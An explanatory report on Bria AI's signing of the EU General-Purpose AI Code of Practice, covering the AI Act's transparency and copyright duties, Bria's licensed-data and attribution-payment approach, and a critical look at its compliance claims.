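# Bria AI and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

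## What did Bria sign, and who else signed?

Bria AI signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. Most of the best-known AI developers also signed it. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission released it on 10 July 2025. It gives developers a practical way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Bria makes image generators and says it trains them only on pictures it has licensed, with nothing collected from the web.

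Bria Artificial Intelligence Ltd., based in Tel Aviv, sells image generation to businesses. Customers can run its models themselves, use them through an online interface, or have Bria train private versions on the customer's own material. According to Bria's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) and the accompanying copyright policy, the company gets its training images from data partners under commercial contracts and pays them repeatedly, in proportion to their measured influence on what the models produce. Its model Bria 3.2, which generates images from written prompts, has been on the EU market since 10 June 2025. It has 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which makes it a third of the size of comparable open models, according to the product description in Hugging Face's *Bria 3.2*. A newer family of models, FIBO, followed in October 2025.

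### The duties behind the Code

The legal duties come from the AI Act and apply whether or not a provider signs the Code. Article 53 covers every provider of a general-purpose model. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation. It must supply this on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. It must also give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. Finally, it must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, under Article 53(1)(c), and publish a summary of the training content, under Article 53(1)(d).

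Some models under free and open-source licences are exempt from part of this. Bria 3.2 is unlikely to qualify because, although anyone can ask for its weights, the European Open Source AI Index's *Bria* lists its licence as CC-BY-NC-4.0, which forbids commercial use.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", a class meant for the most advanced systems. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, they must test their models, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and assess and mitigate risks at EU level. They must also secure the models against attack, notify the Commission and report incidents. Bria is not known to have a model in this class.

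The Code follows the same division. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are open to every provider. The Transparency chapter comes with a standard form for documenting a model. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55. *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), counts 40 measures across the three chapters.

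Article 56 of the Act provided for such a code and set 2 May 2025 as the date for it to be ready. Drafting began in July 2024 and missed that date. Thirteen experts wrote the code, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, and nearly 1,400 people took part in the first round. The first three drafts left the interested parties dissatisfied, and the fourth, which became the final text, had a mixed reception. Copyright was one of the clearer disputes. According to Marcelin and Apraxine, rightsholders wanted strict technical measures on the use of their works in training, while model providers wanted more freedom.

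The Code is not legally binding by itself. It has legal weight because the AI Office and the AI Board (one representative per member state) assessed it as adequate on 1 August 2025. Since then, signatories have been able to rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission could also give the Code general validity in the EU through an implementing act, unless member states' experts rejected the draft by a qualified majority. Reliance on the Code is also provisional. For systemic-risk models, Article 55(2) allows it only until a harmonised European standard exists (the article is reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*).

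### What a signature brings

To sign the code, someone with authority to bind the company completes a single form and sends it to the AI Office. Any provider may sign, as may a company that only expects to become one. By signing, providers "signal their intent to adhere" (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). The procedure the Commission describes does not include an inspection of the company's models or paperwork before its name goes on the public list.

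In return, the company gets simpler supervision. The European Commission says in its questions and answers on signing that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code. A provider that doesn't sign has to report its own measures to the AI Office, and the Commission expects it to explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. But the Commission has not promised signatories any limit on such requests.

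A signatory may withdraw at any time, though it then has to satisfy the Act by other means. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text. It also said at the outset that it would assume good faith and would not necessarily treat a company as having broken its commitments if it had yet to implement every measure. A company's presence on the list in August 2025 is therefore good evidence that it intended to follow the Code, but rather weak evidence of what it was already doing.

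### The timetable

Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) had announced. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules against new models since 2 August 2026. It can enforce them against older models from 2 August 2027, the date the trade site TechInformed gave for the end of their transitional period. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher.

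Bria released models both before and after the cut-off. Bria 3.2 went on sale in the EU less than two months before it, so the company has until August 2027 to make that model comply with the rules, but it issued documents for the model in September 2025. According to Bria, FIBO reached the EU market on or about 29 October 2025, FIBO Lite on or about 1 December 2025, and FIBO Edit on or about 16 January 2026. These three models have no transitional period, and the AI Office can already enforce the rules against them.

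The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, did not move these dates. The provisions on general-purpose models "continue to apply as planned", the National Law Review reports, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which takes the Omnibus into account, still lists 2 August 2025 as their start date. The Omnibus did postpone obligations for many high-risk AI systems, a separate category, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and it gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

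### Can an image generator be "general-purpose"?

The label can apply to a program that only makes pictures, though it fits a chatbot more obviously. The Commission set out the test in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), issued on 18 July 2025. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) summarises the two conditions. Training must have used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication), and the model must be able to generate language, or to produce images or video from text.

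The Commission calls this threshold an "indicative criterion", as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* highlights, so falling above or below it does not decide the matter alone. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier working paper had set the threshold at 10²², a tenth of the final figure.

Neither Bria's customer notice of September 2025 nor its public summaries of August 2026 give the amount of computation that went into training. An outsider can only estimate it. The usual rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the small pieces into which a model divides its input) and then by six, because each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way through the model and about four more when training corrects the parameters afterwards. For Bria 3.2 the public figures are 4 billion parameters and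 479 million images. The number of tokens per image is an assumption:

6 × (4 × 10⁹ parameters) × (479 × 10⁶ images × 4,096 tokens) ≈ 4.7 × 10²² operations

The 4,096 figure comes from the model's design. The model's default image is 1,024 pixels square, and a component called an autoencoder shrinks each side eightfold, to 128. If the model then groups the result into two-by-two blocks, as the Flux image models do, it processes 64 × 64, or 4,096, tokens. That grouping is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because Hugging Face's documentation describes Bria's generation code as an adaptation of the code for Flux.

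On this estimate, one pass through the images would take a little under half of the Commission's threshold of 10²³ operations, so slightly more than two passes would cross it. Captions would add only about 1%, even at Bria's maximum of 19.2 billion text tokens. The number of passes Bria made is unknown. Developers also often begin training on smaller images, which takes far less compute. At 512 pixels a side, the same pass would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations. Bria 3.2 could therefore fall on either side of 10²³, but one full-size pass would have exceeded the working paper's figure of 10²².

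The estimate is more useful for the question of systemic risk. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations, and Bria 3.2 would have needed more than 200 full-size passes to reach it. Models can also be classified as posing systemic risk on other grounds under the Act, but Bria is very unlikely to qualify because of computation.

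Bria's copyright policy counts both the Bria 3.x and FIBO families among its general-purpose models. This is the company's own classification, and signing the Code does not confirm it, because even prospective providers may sign.

### Bria among the signatories

The Commission announced the first signatories on Friday 1 August 2025. Kroet's Euronews report, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, puts their number at about 26 but does not mention Bria. A copy of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) from Monday 4 August lists exactly 26 names, including Bria AI. Unless one company replaced another over that weekend, Bria was among the first 26. Its exact signing date is not public, but it must lie between the Code's release on 10 July and 4 August. This fits the Commission's request that providers with a model already on the market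 sign before 1 August.

The list of signatories had grown to 28 names by April 2026, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Copies of the page from 1 August 2026, the day before enforcement began, and from September list only 21.

| Date of the list | Names | New since the previous copy | Gone since the previous copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | | |
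| April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, re-inventa | Re-AuditIA |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |
| September 2026 | 21 | none | none |

The Commission does not explain on its page why these companies are no longer listed. They may have withdrawn, as they were free to do, or the Commission may have removed them, perhaps because they did not develop general-purpose models. None of them was a major developer. Bria is one of 18 companies listed in all four copies.

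Most of the large Western laboratories also signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories had no company based in China. The closest comparison for Bria is Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models. It was not on the list in August 2025 but had been added by April 2026, so Bria signed between a few days and eight months earlier.

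Several large signatories had reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said it remained concerned that the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". It was particularly worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. The copyright and trade secret concerns relate to the subjects of the Code's Copyright and Transparency chapters, the two that matter most to Bria. Microsoft's head of European government affairs, Nanna-Louize Linde, wrote that the Act "would benefit from simplification".

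xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, turned those two chapters down. It signed only Safety and Security, accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", as TechInformed reported, and now has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta refused the whole Code. It argued that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", in the statement that Kroet quotes. The Act applies to Meta all the same. Nor does the company reject every code of this kind, since the European Commission names it among the signatories of a separate 2026 code on marking AI-generated content.

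Signatories have also had a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, since early 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force* that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had joined. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered the Safety and Security chapter and the Copyright chapter, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

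Bria signed the Code, but it is less clear which chapters it accepted. The Commission's list notes omitted chapters for only one company, xAI, so Bria presumably accepted at least Transparency and Copyright. It is harder to tell whether Bria also accepted Safety and Security. A provider without a systemic-risk model may choose to sign that chapter and is then expected to specify which of its models the chapter will cover, but the public list does not record who has done so. Bria's September 2025 notice mentions its transparency commitments and copyright policy, but not the Safety and Security chapter.

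## What do the copyright and transparency chapters ask of a company that licenses its data?

The two chapters that Bria appears to have accepted contain eight measures, five on copyright and three on transparency. Two of the copyright measures apply only to companies that collect training data from the web, so they require almost nothing of Bria. The other six apply to Bria in the same way as they apply to Google or OpenAI.

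Much of the Copyright chapter concerns web crawling because of how EU copyright law treats copying. Anyone who copies a protected picture needs the rightsholder's consent unless an exception applies. The text and data mining exception, in Article 4 of Directive (EU) 2019/790, allows copying for automated analysis if the copier has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not objected. Lawyers widely take it to cover AI training, according to Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act*. A company that relies on the exception must therefore find and obey these objections, known as rights reservations, on every site it crawls.

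A company with a licence has consent and doesn't need the exception. But if an agency sells it a picture without the right to license that picture for AI training, the company has no valid consent and needs an exception.

### A written copyright policy

Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to write a copyright policy for all the general-purpose models it places on the EU market, keep it up to date and carry it out. The policy must be a single document that incorporates the chapter's measures, and the signatory must make particular people or departments responsible for it. Signatories don't have to publish the policy, but the Code encourages them to publish a summary.

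Bria went further and published the whole policy in its *EU AI Act* (2025), a packet of compliance documents dated 1 September 2025. The policy is most detailed on suppliers, who must guarantee that they have authority to license the pictures for AI training, that humans made the pictures, and that releases cover any identifiable people or property. Suppliers must also keep records showing how the rights passed from the creator to the seller, and accept periodic audits. Bria says an automated system catalogues every picture with a link to its origin.

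The policy does not name who at Bria is responsible for carrying it out. The measure doesn't require Bria to publish this, so the company may have assigned responsibility internally. Bria's *EU AI Act* (2026), a packet dated 6 January, repeats the September text of the policy. Bria had released FIBO and FIBO Lite by then, but the policy covers the company's general-purpose models as a group, so the new releases alone did not make it out of date. Bria revised the policy in August 2026.

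### The measures on web crawling

Under Measure 1.2, signatories that crawl the web must not get around paywalls or similar barriers. They must also exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area recognise as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale.

Measure 1.3, on rights reservations, requires companies to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner specifies which pages crawlers should avoid. The crawlers must also follow other machine-readable objections, such as metadata attached to an image, if a standards body has adopted the format or if the format is technically mature, widely used and generally agreed in EU-level talks. Companies must publish information about their crawlers and let affected rightsholders sign up for automatic notice when it changes.

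Both measures apply only if a signatory uses crawlers or has someone else use them for it. Bria says that it "does not and will not engage in web-crawling activities" and that it doesn't train on publicly accessible online content. This is the most specific answer in its policy, since a single counterexample would disprove it. If it is true, the two measures leave Bria with only an invitation to join voluntary talks on standards for rights reservations. Bria also promises to maintain systems for respecting reservations "if applicable", but it is hard to see when they would apply.

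A company that has not signed the Code can be in the same position. One example is Getty Images, which offers an image generator built on Bria's FIBO Lite (Getty Images, 2026). In the official template for the public summary of training content, providers state whether they have signed the Code and how they respect rights reservations. Bria stated that it had signed and Getty that it had not, but both answered the question about rights reservations by stating that they do no scraping.

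Web material could still reach Bria's models indirectly. A supplier might have gathered pictures from the web before selling them, and Measure 1.3 makes clear that EU copyright law still applies when a signatory uses content that third parties scraped. The guarantees and audits in Bria's supplier contracts therefore matter more to it than the crawling rules. Bria also uses other companies' AI models to write captions for its training images. In September 2025, it did not name those models or describe their training data. The crawling measures probably don't cover the caption models, because whoever trained them was not crawling on Bria's behalf.

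### Infringing outputs and complaints

Measure 1.4 matters to Bria even though the company licenses its training data, because a licence to train on a photograph doesn't necessarily include the right to give customers near-copies of it. The measure requires signatories to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. Clifford Chance points out that the AI Act itself has no requirements for model outputs, so signatories accept obligations here beyond those in the Act.

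Bria's terms specifically forbid customers to generate infringing content or circumvent the safeguards. Bria describes the safeguards only generally. It lists content filters, real-time monitoring, regular testing and post-generation checks for possible violations, but does not explain how the filters work or publish any test results.

Bria does not say how often Bria 3.2 reproduces training pictures, though that rate would be useful. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) cites earlier research in which models trained on about a billion images produced near-identical copies roughly once in a million outputs. Bria also says its protections apply equally when customers run a model on their own computers, but it does not explain how real-time monitoring works there.

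Bria's choice of training data may be the stronger safeguard. Suppliers have to guarantee that their pictures contain no public figures or copyrighted fictional characters, and a model trained without pictures of a character is less likely to draw it. Under the copyright chapter's recitals (its introductory statements), measures that must be proportionate should suit the provider's size, so Bria need not do as much as the largest laboratories.

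Measure 1.5 requires signatories to give rightsholders an electronic contact point and a way to submit complaints. Signatories must handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered. Bria gives an email address and accepts complaints about its copyright commitments, possible infringement and rights reservations, which is specific enough for a rightsholder to use. Neither Bria nor the Code sets a deadline for replying.

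### How Bria decides whom to pay

Bria's policy also rejects one-off payments for training data in favour of recurring payments to data partners. The Copyright chapter does not require signatories to pay anyone. Bria's *Attribution Technology* advertises the technology behind these payments as "EU AI Act aligned out of the box", but this does not mean that the Act calls for such a system.

According to Bria, the process starts with a database of all the training images. The system converts each image into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent features such as composition, style, objects and texture. When a model generates a picture, the system searches the database for training images with similar features. It then creates an "attribution vector", which records which images count and their relative weights. Bria says nobody can reconstruct the source images from this vector,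 and that the whole step adds less than 50 milliseconds. For customers who run the models themselves, a separate program keeps a log from which Bria can calculate payments.

To work out the payments, Bria scores training images by their relevance to the main concepts in the output. Only images that score above a threshold earn money, and Bria caps how many can share it. Bria does not state the threshold or the cap.

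When a prompt asks for an unusual subject, fewer training images share the payment. Bria's chief executive, Yair Adato, demonstrated this in 2023 for Digiday's *Startup debuts new AI models trained on Getty Images and other content*. For an image generated from the prompt "ocean sun", 621 training images would earn a reward, compared with only 100 for "blue rose". If both outputs brought in the same amount and it were split equally, each blue rose image would earn about six times as much as each ocean image, but the actual shares depend on the scores.

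Digiday reported that Bria at that time kept half of its revenue and gave the other half to data owners and creators. Adato did not say exactly how much artists would receive. Bria now has more than 30 data partners. Its policy does not specify how much of a partner's income goes to individual photographers.

The patents describe the method only in outline. *Attributing generated visual content to training examples* (Adato, Achituv and colleagues, 2024), granted in November 2024, describes comparing the properties of a generated image with those of the training images, attributing the image to a subgroup of them, and updating a record for the source of that subgroup. Patent Leaderboard's *Ori Liberman* lists two more Bria patents, from 2024 and 2025, on attribution based on the user's prompt. But Bria now says its system has an advantage because it works from the output rather than the prompt,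 so the patents don't reliably show what it runs.

The method Bria describes measures resemblance, but a training image can resemble an output without having influenced it. Dai and Gifford tested this difference directly by building image generators from many components, each trained separately on a different part of the data. They could then switch off every component trained on a given picture, or on any work by a given artist, to find out what the generator would have produced without that material.

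They trained 24 of these generators on between 256 and 162,770 images. The more images a generator was trained on, the less its output changed when they removed any one picture, person or artist. Attribution by similarity also became less reliable. One generator trained on 50,000 artworks produced an image whose closest match was a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones, but the image stayed largely the same after they removed all of Jones's work.

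Bria 3.2 was trained on 479 million images, nearly 3,000 times as many as in the largest training set in the study. Dai and Gifford did not test Bria's system, so their findings don't refute it. They looked for a single picture, person or artist responsible for an output, and they leave open whether outputs can be attributed to larger groups. Bria credits many images at once, and its partners include stock agencies with far larger collections than any single artist. Still, the findings weaken Bria's claim to measure each contributor's impact. A similarity score may be a fair way to divide money, and licensors can accept it as one, but it does not establish whose pictures shaped the output.

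### The Transparency chapter

Nothing in the Transparency chapter is easier for a company that licenses its data. As Oliver and Bommasani explain in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, it contains three measures:

- **Measure 1.1:** The provider must have documentation ready when it places a model on the market, and must update it when relevant details change. It must keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's market release, which for Bria 3.2 means June 2035.
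- **Measure 1.2:** The provider must publish contact details for requests. It must give the AI Office the information it needs, by the deadline in the Office's request. Companies that build on the model receive the parts of the documentation meant for them. They can also ask for anything else they need to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days.
- **Measure 1.3:** The provider must check the quality of the documentation, protect it from unintended changes and keep it as evidence of compliance.

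Signatories can record all this in the Code's *Model Documentation Form* or in a format of their own. The form divides the information by recipient, and the AI Office and national authorities receive their parts only if the AI Office requests them.

| Information in the form | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, release dates, any earlier model it modifies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
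| Architecture, types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Acceptable use policy, intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |
| Type and origin of data, how the provider processed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected data, checks for unsuitable sources and bias | Yes | Yes | No |
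| Training methods and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training time | Days | Range | No |
| Computation used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used in training, computation needed to run the model | Yes | Yes | No |

The form's entry on computation would show whether Bria 3.2 crossed the Commission's threshold of 10²³ operations, but the Code does not entitle customers or the public to see it. Regulators who receive information from the form must keep it confidential. If a provider cannot estimate its energy use because a hardware or computing supplier has not given it the necessary data, it may enter "N/A" but must explain what is missing.

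For Bria, the most revealing entry may be the one on how it obtained its data. A provider that got data from third parties must describe how it acquired the rights, unless its public summary already does so. This gives the AI Office a chance to ask about the licences that Bria's whole position depends on.

Bria says it published the entire form in September 2025 and that it only had to give the form to customers on request. The Code does not require publication. But according to the form's introduction, providers should make the customers' part available proactively, and may wait for a request only from the authorities. Customers are not entitled to the rest of the form, so publishing all of it would go well beyond the Code.

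### The public summary

The form and the public summary of training content fulfil different duties. The form is the Code's optional format for the technical documentation required by Article 53(1)(a) and (b), and it covers the whole model. The summary covers only the training content. Providers must publish it whether or not they sign the Code, even if their models qualify for the open-source exemption.

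The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires much less detail about licensed data than about scraped data. A company that crawls the web must describe its crawlers and list the domains in the top 10% by amount of content scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains. A company that licenses its data only has to confirm that it has licensing agreements and state which types of content they cover. Bria answered "Yes" and "Image" in that part of its September 2025 summary. Elsewhere in the summary, it gave more detail than required, including the exact number of images where a broad range would have been enough.

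The Commission justifies the lighter rule by saying that rightsholders who license their work are parties to the agreements and already know about them. That makes sense for an agency that signed a contract with Bria, but is less convincing for a photographer whose agency signed. The rule also gives outsiders no way to check the licences. As a result, the summary can reveal less about a company's sources when it pays for its data than when it scrapes it.

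### Rightsholders' objections

Fortune (2025) reported in March 2025 that rightsholders were dissatisfied with the drafts. They were also dissatisfied with the final text, which 40 organisations rejected once it was published, in IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025). The organisations called it "a missed opportunity" and argued that Article 53 was meant to help rightsholders enforce their rights, but that the Code and the template mainly served companies that use their work without permission.

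Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice Published* is more favourable. The organisation took part in the copyright working group and credits the final text with turning most of the relevant measures from "best" or "reasonable" efforts into firm commitments. It also found gaps: the rule on pirate sites covers only commercial-scale infringement, and signatories have to recognise newer kinds of opt-out only once these meet conditions that may depend on future talks.

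The copyright chapter's recitals address the charge that the Code takes away rightsholders' rights. They state that following the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law, which remains for the courts to interpret, and that existing agreements with rightsholders continue unchanged. Signatories also acknowledge that using protected work requires prior consent unless an exception applies. A rightsholder therefore loses no legal claim when a company signs. The recitals do not resolve the complaint that these rights are hard to enforce. To bring a claim, rightsholders first have to find out that a company used their work, and a list of the largest domains will not help many of them do that.

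Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) also finds a "subtle weakening of copyright enforcement", but from the opposite point of view. It argues that strict enforcement would deprive Europe of access to the best models, and that negotiating with millions of small web publishers could cost more than the licences are worth. It adds that collective licensing would not solve the problem of tracking how models use each work and valuing that use. Bria tries to reduce the number of contracts by working through agencies, and to assign value with its attribution system. Both are easier with stock photographs, which agencies have already gathered and cleared, than with the open web.

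CEPIC, the picture agencies' trade body, was among the 40 organisations that rejected the Code. Eight weeks later it published *Bria Achieves Full EU AI Act Compliance* (2025), which closely follows Bria's own announcement and is not an independent check. The two positions are consistent because CEPIC's members make their living from licences, and Bria buys them. But buying licences gives Bria no advantage under the Code, because a company that crawls the web, obeys every rights reservation and pays no one can satisfy the same Copyright chapter.

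## What has Bria said about the AI Act?

Bria campaigned for strict copyright rules before it signed the Code, and made its most detailed argument to the US government. In February 2025 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should contain. Bria replied with *America's AI Crossroads* (2025), signed by Vered Horesh, who is now the company's chief AI strategy officer.

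Bria presented the AI Act as a reason for the US to keep its copyright law strong. It wrote that the Act was "advancing strong copyright protections" for European creators, and that the US would become "an outlier" if it did the opposite. This description is generous, because the Act leaves the text and data mining exception in place and doesn't oblige anyone to license training data. Bria asked the US to reject broad exemptions for AI training under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. A US rule that rejected those exemptions could be stricter than the European one.

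Bria also wanted federal agencies to favour models trained on licensed content when they buy AI, and proposed a voluntary federal certificate for such models. It wanted to deny copyright protection to works made with models whose developers had relied on fair use.

Bria's best argument is that film studios and publishers cannot risk using AI trained on unauthorised copies, so licensed models spread faster in those industries. Bria sells to media companies and is in a position to know, though it gives no sales figures. It also claims that up to 50% of AI development resources go into filters, legal reviews and similar precautions, but cites no source for the number.

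The national security argument is weaker. Bria says a duty to license would let American rightsholders keep their works from developers in China and Russia. But copyright law is largely territorial, so an American rule would mostly bind developers in America, and Bria itself says that China already scrapes American content aggressively.

Bria also accuses AI companies of a double standard, saying they pay for chips and engineers but expect training material for free. Bria assumes here that a photographer can refuse to let AI companies train on a photo, just as a chip maker can refuse to hand over a chip, which is the legal question in dispute.

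In a later blog post, Bria rejected OpenAI and Google's argument that copyright restrictions would give China the lead in AI. Both companies later signed the same Code as Bria.

Bria's chief executive, Yair Adato, has talked to the press more about licensing than about the Act. In City AM's *Meet the AI startup getting ahead of regulation and artist copyright protection*, which seems to date from 2023 based on the lawsuits it covers, Adato said Bria had "solved some of the hard problems that regulation needs to address now". Bria 3.2 launched publicly in June 2025, two weeks before the Code came out. According to PetaPixel's *Ethical AI Image Generator Bria Releases Next-Gen Model* (2025), Adato said at the time that smaller, ethically trained models could perform as well as larger ones built on scraped data. Horesh called every image from Bria "a vote for a sustainable creative ecosystem".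 Neither mentioned the AI Act in the remarks PetaPixel quotes.

Bria's social media post about the launch described the model as "open-sourced", while Adato called it a "source code available" model. Adato's wording is more accurate, since the non-commercial licence probably keeps the model outside the Act's open-source exemption.

### The claim of "full compliance"

Bria made its main statement about its own compliance in a public notice effective 1 September 2025. It announced that it had signed the Code, had "successfully complied" with its requirements, and was "among the first to demonstrate full compliance" with the AI Act. It added that its work proved that responsible AI development is "commercially viable". CEPIC carried the notice on 24 September under a headline claiming full compliance with the Act. The headline left out the Code, which Bria had mentioned in its own title. Bria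 reissued the notice in January 2026 without changing the compliance claim.

Legally, "full compliance" with the Act covers much more than the Code, which the European Commission links only to Articles 53 and 55. Other parts of the Act prohibit certain uses of AI, regulate high-risk systems and require companies to mark AI-generated content. Bria's notice does not address any of these, and some did not yet apply in September 2025.

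*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) states that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance even with Articles 53 and 55. According to Mishcon de Reya's *The General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), signatories also get no presumption of conformity, a rule that would make regulators treat them as compliant until someone showed otherwise. The AI Office can therefore still find that a signatory has broken the Act.

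The recitals of the Code's copyright chapter state that following the Code does not amount to compliance with copyright law, so a company could carry out every measure in the chapter and still infringe. Signatories remain responsible for checking their policies against each member state's version of the rules, and may be liable if they don't.

Bria overlooked this possibility in its copyright policy of September 2025, where it wrote that its refusal to crawl the web "ensures complete compliance with copyright obligations". In the version of 2 August 2026, Bria says instead that the approach "substantially reduces the copyright risk". The newer wording is right, because a supplier's guarantee may let Bria recover money from a supplier who breaks it, but it does not replace a photographer's missing consent.

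No regulator had confirmed Bria's September assessment of itself either, since the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules. Bria could have made the narrower, more defensible claim that it had prepared, for one model, the documents required by two chapters of the Code.

### "As a European company"

Bria calls itself "a European company" when introducing its work on the AI Act in *Enterprise-Grade Security and Compliance*, its compliance page for customers. However, its public summaries of August 2026 give its address as Tel Aviv, and its US submission mentions offices only in Tel Aviv and New York. Bria may have meant "European" loosely, but Israel is outside the EU, and the Act has an extra rule for providers established outside the EU.

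Article 54, as translated on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires such a provider to appoint an authorised representative established in the Union before placing a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and cooperates with the AI Office. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

Bria names Horesh as its authorised representative and gives the company's legal email address, but no address in the EU. It is unclear whether Bria meets the requirement, because Horesh's place of establishment is not public. A company established in the EU would not have needed to name a representative. OpenAI, which provides its models in Europe through an Irish company, answered the same question with "Not applicable" in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026).

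Bria also claims on the compliance page to be "one of the only generative AI providers" to have signed the EU's "voluntary AI Act pilot program". It does not identify the programme, but the most likely candidate is the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges to prepare early for the Act, whose first signatories joined in September 2024. The European Commission says that more than 230 companies have signed, and its list includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Bria. The Commission warns that some names may appear late, so Bria's absence doesn't disprove the claim. If Bria meant the Code, it was not one of only a few providers to sign.

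### Disclosure and the signatories' taskforce

Bria commented on US policy again in February 2026, when two senators introduced the CLEAR Act, which would require developers to disclose more about their training material. In *The CLEAR Act*, Horesh (2026) welcomed the bill and called transparency "a competitive advantage" for developers with clean inputs. The EU's public summary requires little of such developers, but Bria voluntarily names some of its suppliers in its marketing, including Getty Images, Alamy, Envato, Freepik and Depositphotos.

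The signatories' taskforce discussed a method much like Bria's at its second meeting, on 13 March 2026. Participants compared ways to prevent infringing outputs and handle rightsholders' complaints. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances AI copyright safeguards through GPAI taskforce discussions*, one participant presented training on licensed content together with an attribution system to support fair pay.

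Digital Watch does not name the presenter. Bria is an obvious candidate, but another signatory could have developed something similar, so the presentation cannot count as a statement by Bria. Digital Watch describes a system that identifies similarities between outputs and source material. Bria usually makes the stronger claim that it measures each contributor's impact.

### Marking AI-generated images

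In May 2026 Bria published *Article 50 of the EU AI Act*, a guide to a different part of the Act. Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable way. Businesses that use AI must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Bria intended the guide to prepare corporate customers for 2 August 2026, when these duties began to apply.

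Bria explains the duties clearly, but claims that Article 50 "implicitly requires" an audit trail leading back to a model's training data. That reading has little support. Article 50 concerns outputs, and the second draft of the European Commission's accompanying *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) has one section on marking and detecting outputs and another on labelling them. The Act deals with training content in Article 53, which requires a public summary for each model but not a record for each image.

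This interpretation suits Bria because the company offers customers a "Visual Birth Certificate", a periodic report on which licensed sources contributed to their images. Bria also says the draft was published on 3 May 2026, although comments on it were due by 30 March.

Bria says the draft called for several layers of marking: metadata attached to the file, an invisible watermark in the pixels, and a log or fingerprint for when the other marks are gone. Bria attaches the metadata by default using C2PA, a standard that lets a recipient verify where a file came from. It advises customers to ask every supplier about invisible watermarks but does not list one among its own features.

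Bria promised in its undated accountability framework that its marked content "remains trackable and detectable even if modified". But in its copyright policy of August 2026, Bria acknowledges that the metadata can disappear when someone converts or re-encodes a file, and says it is developing more durable marks. Bria tells customers in its own guide that marking must survive routine processing, so the metadata alone would not be enough.

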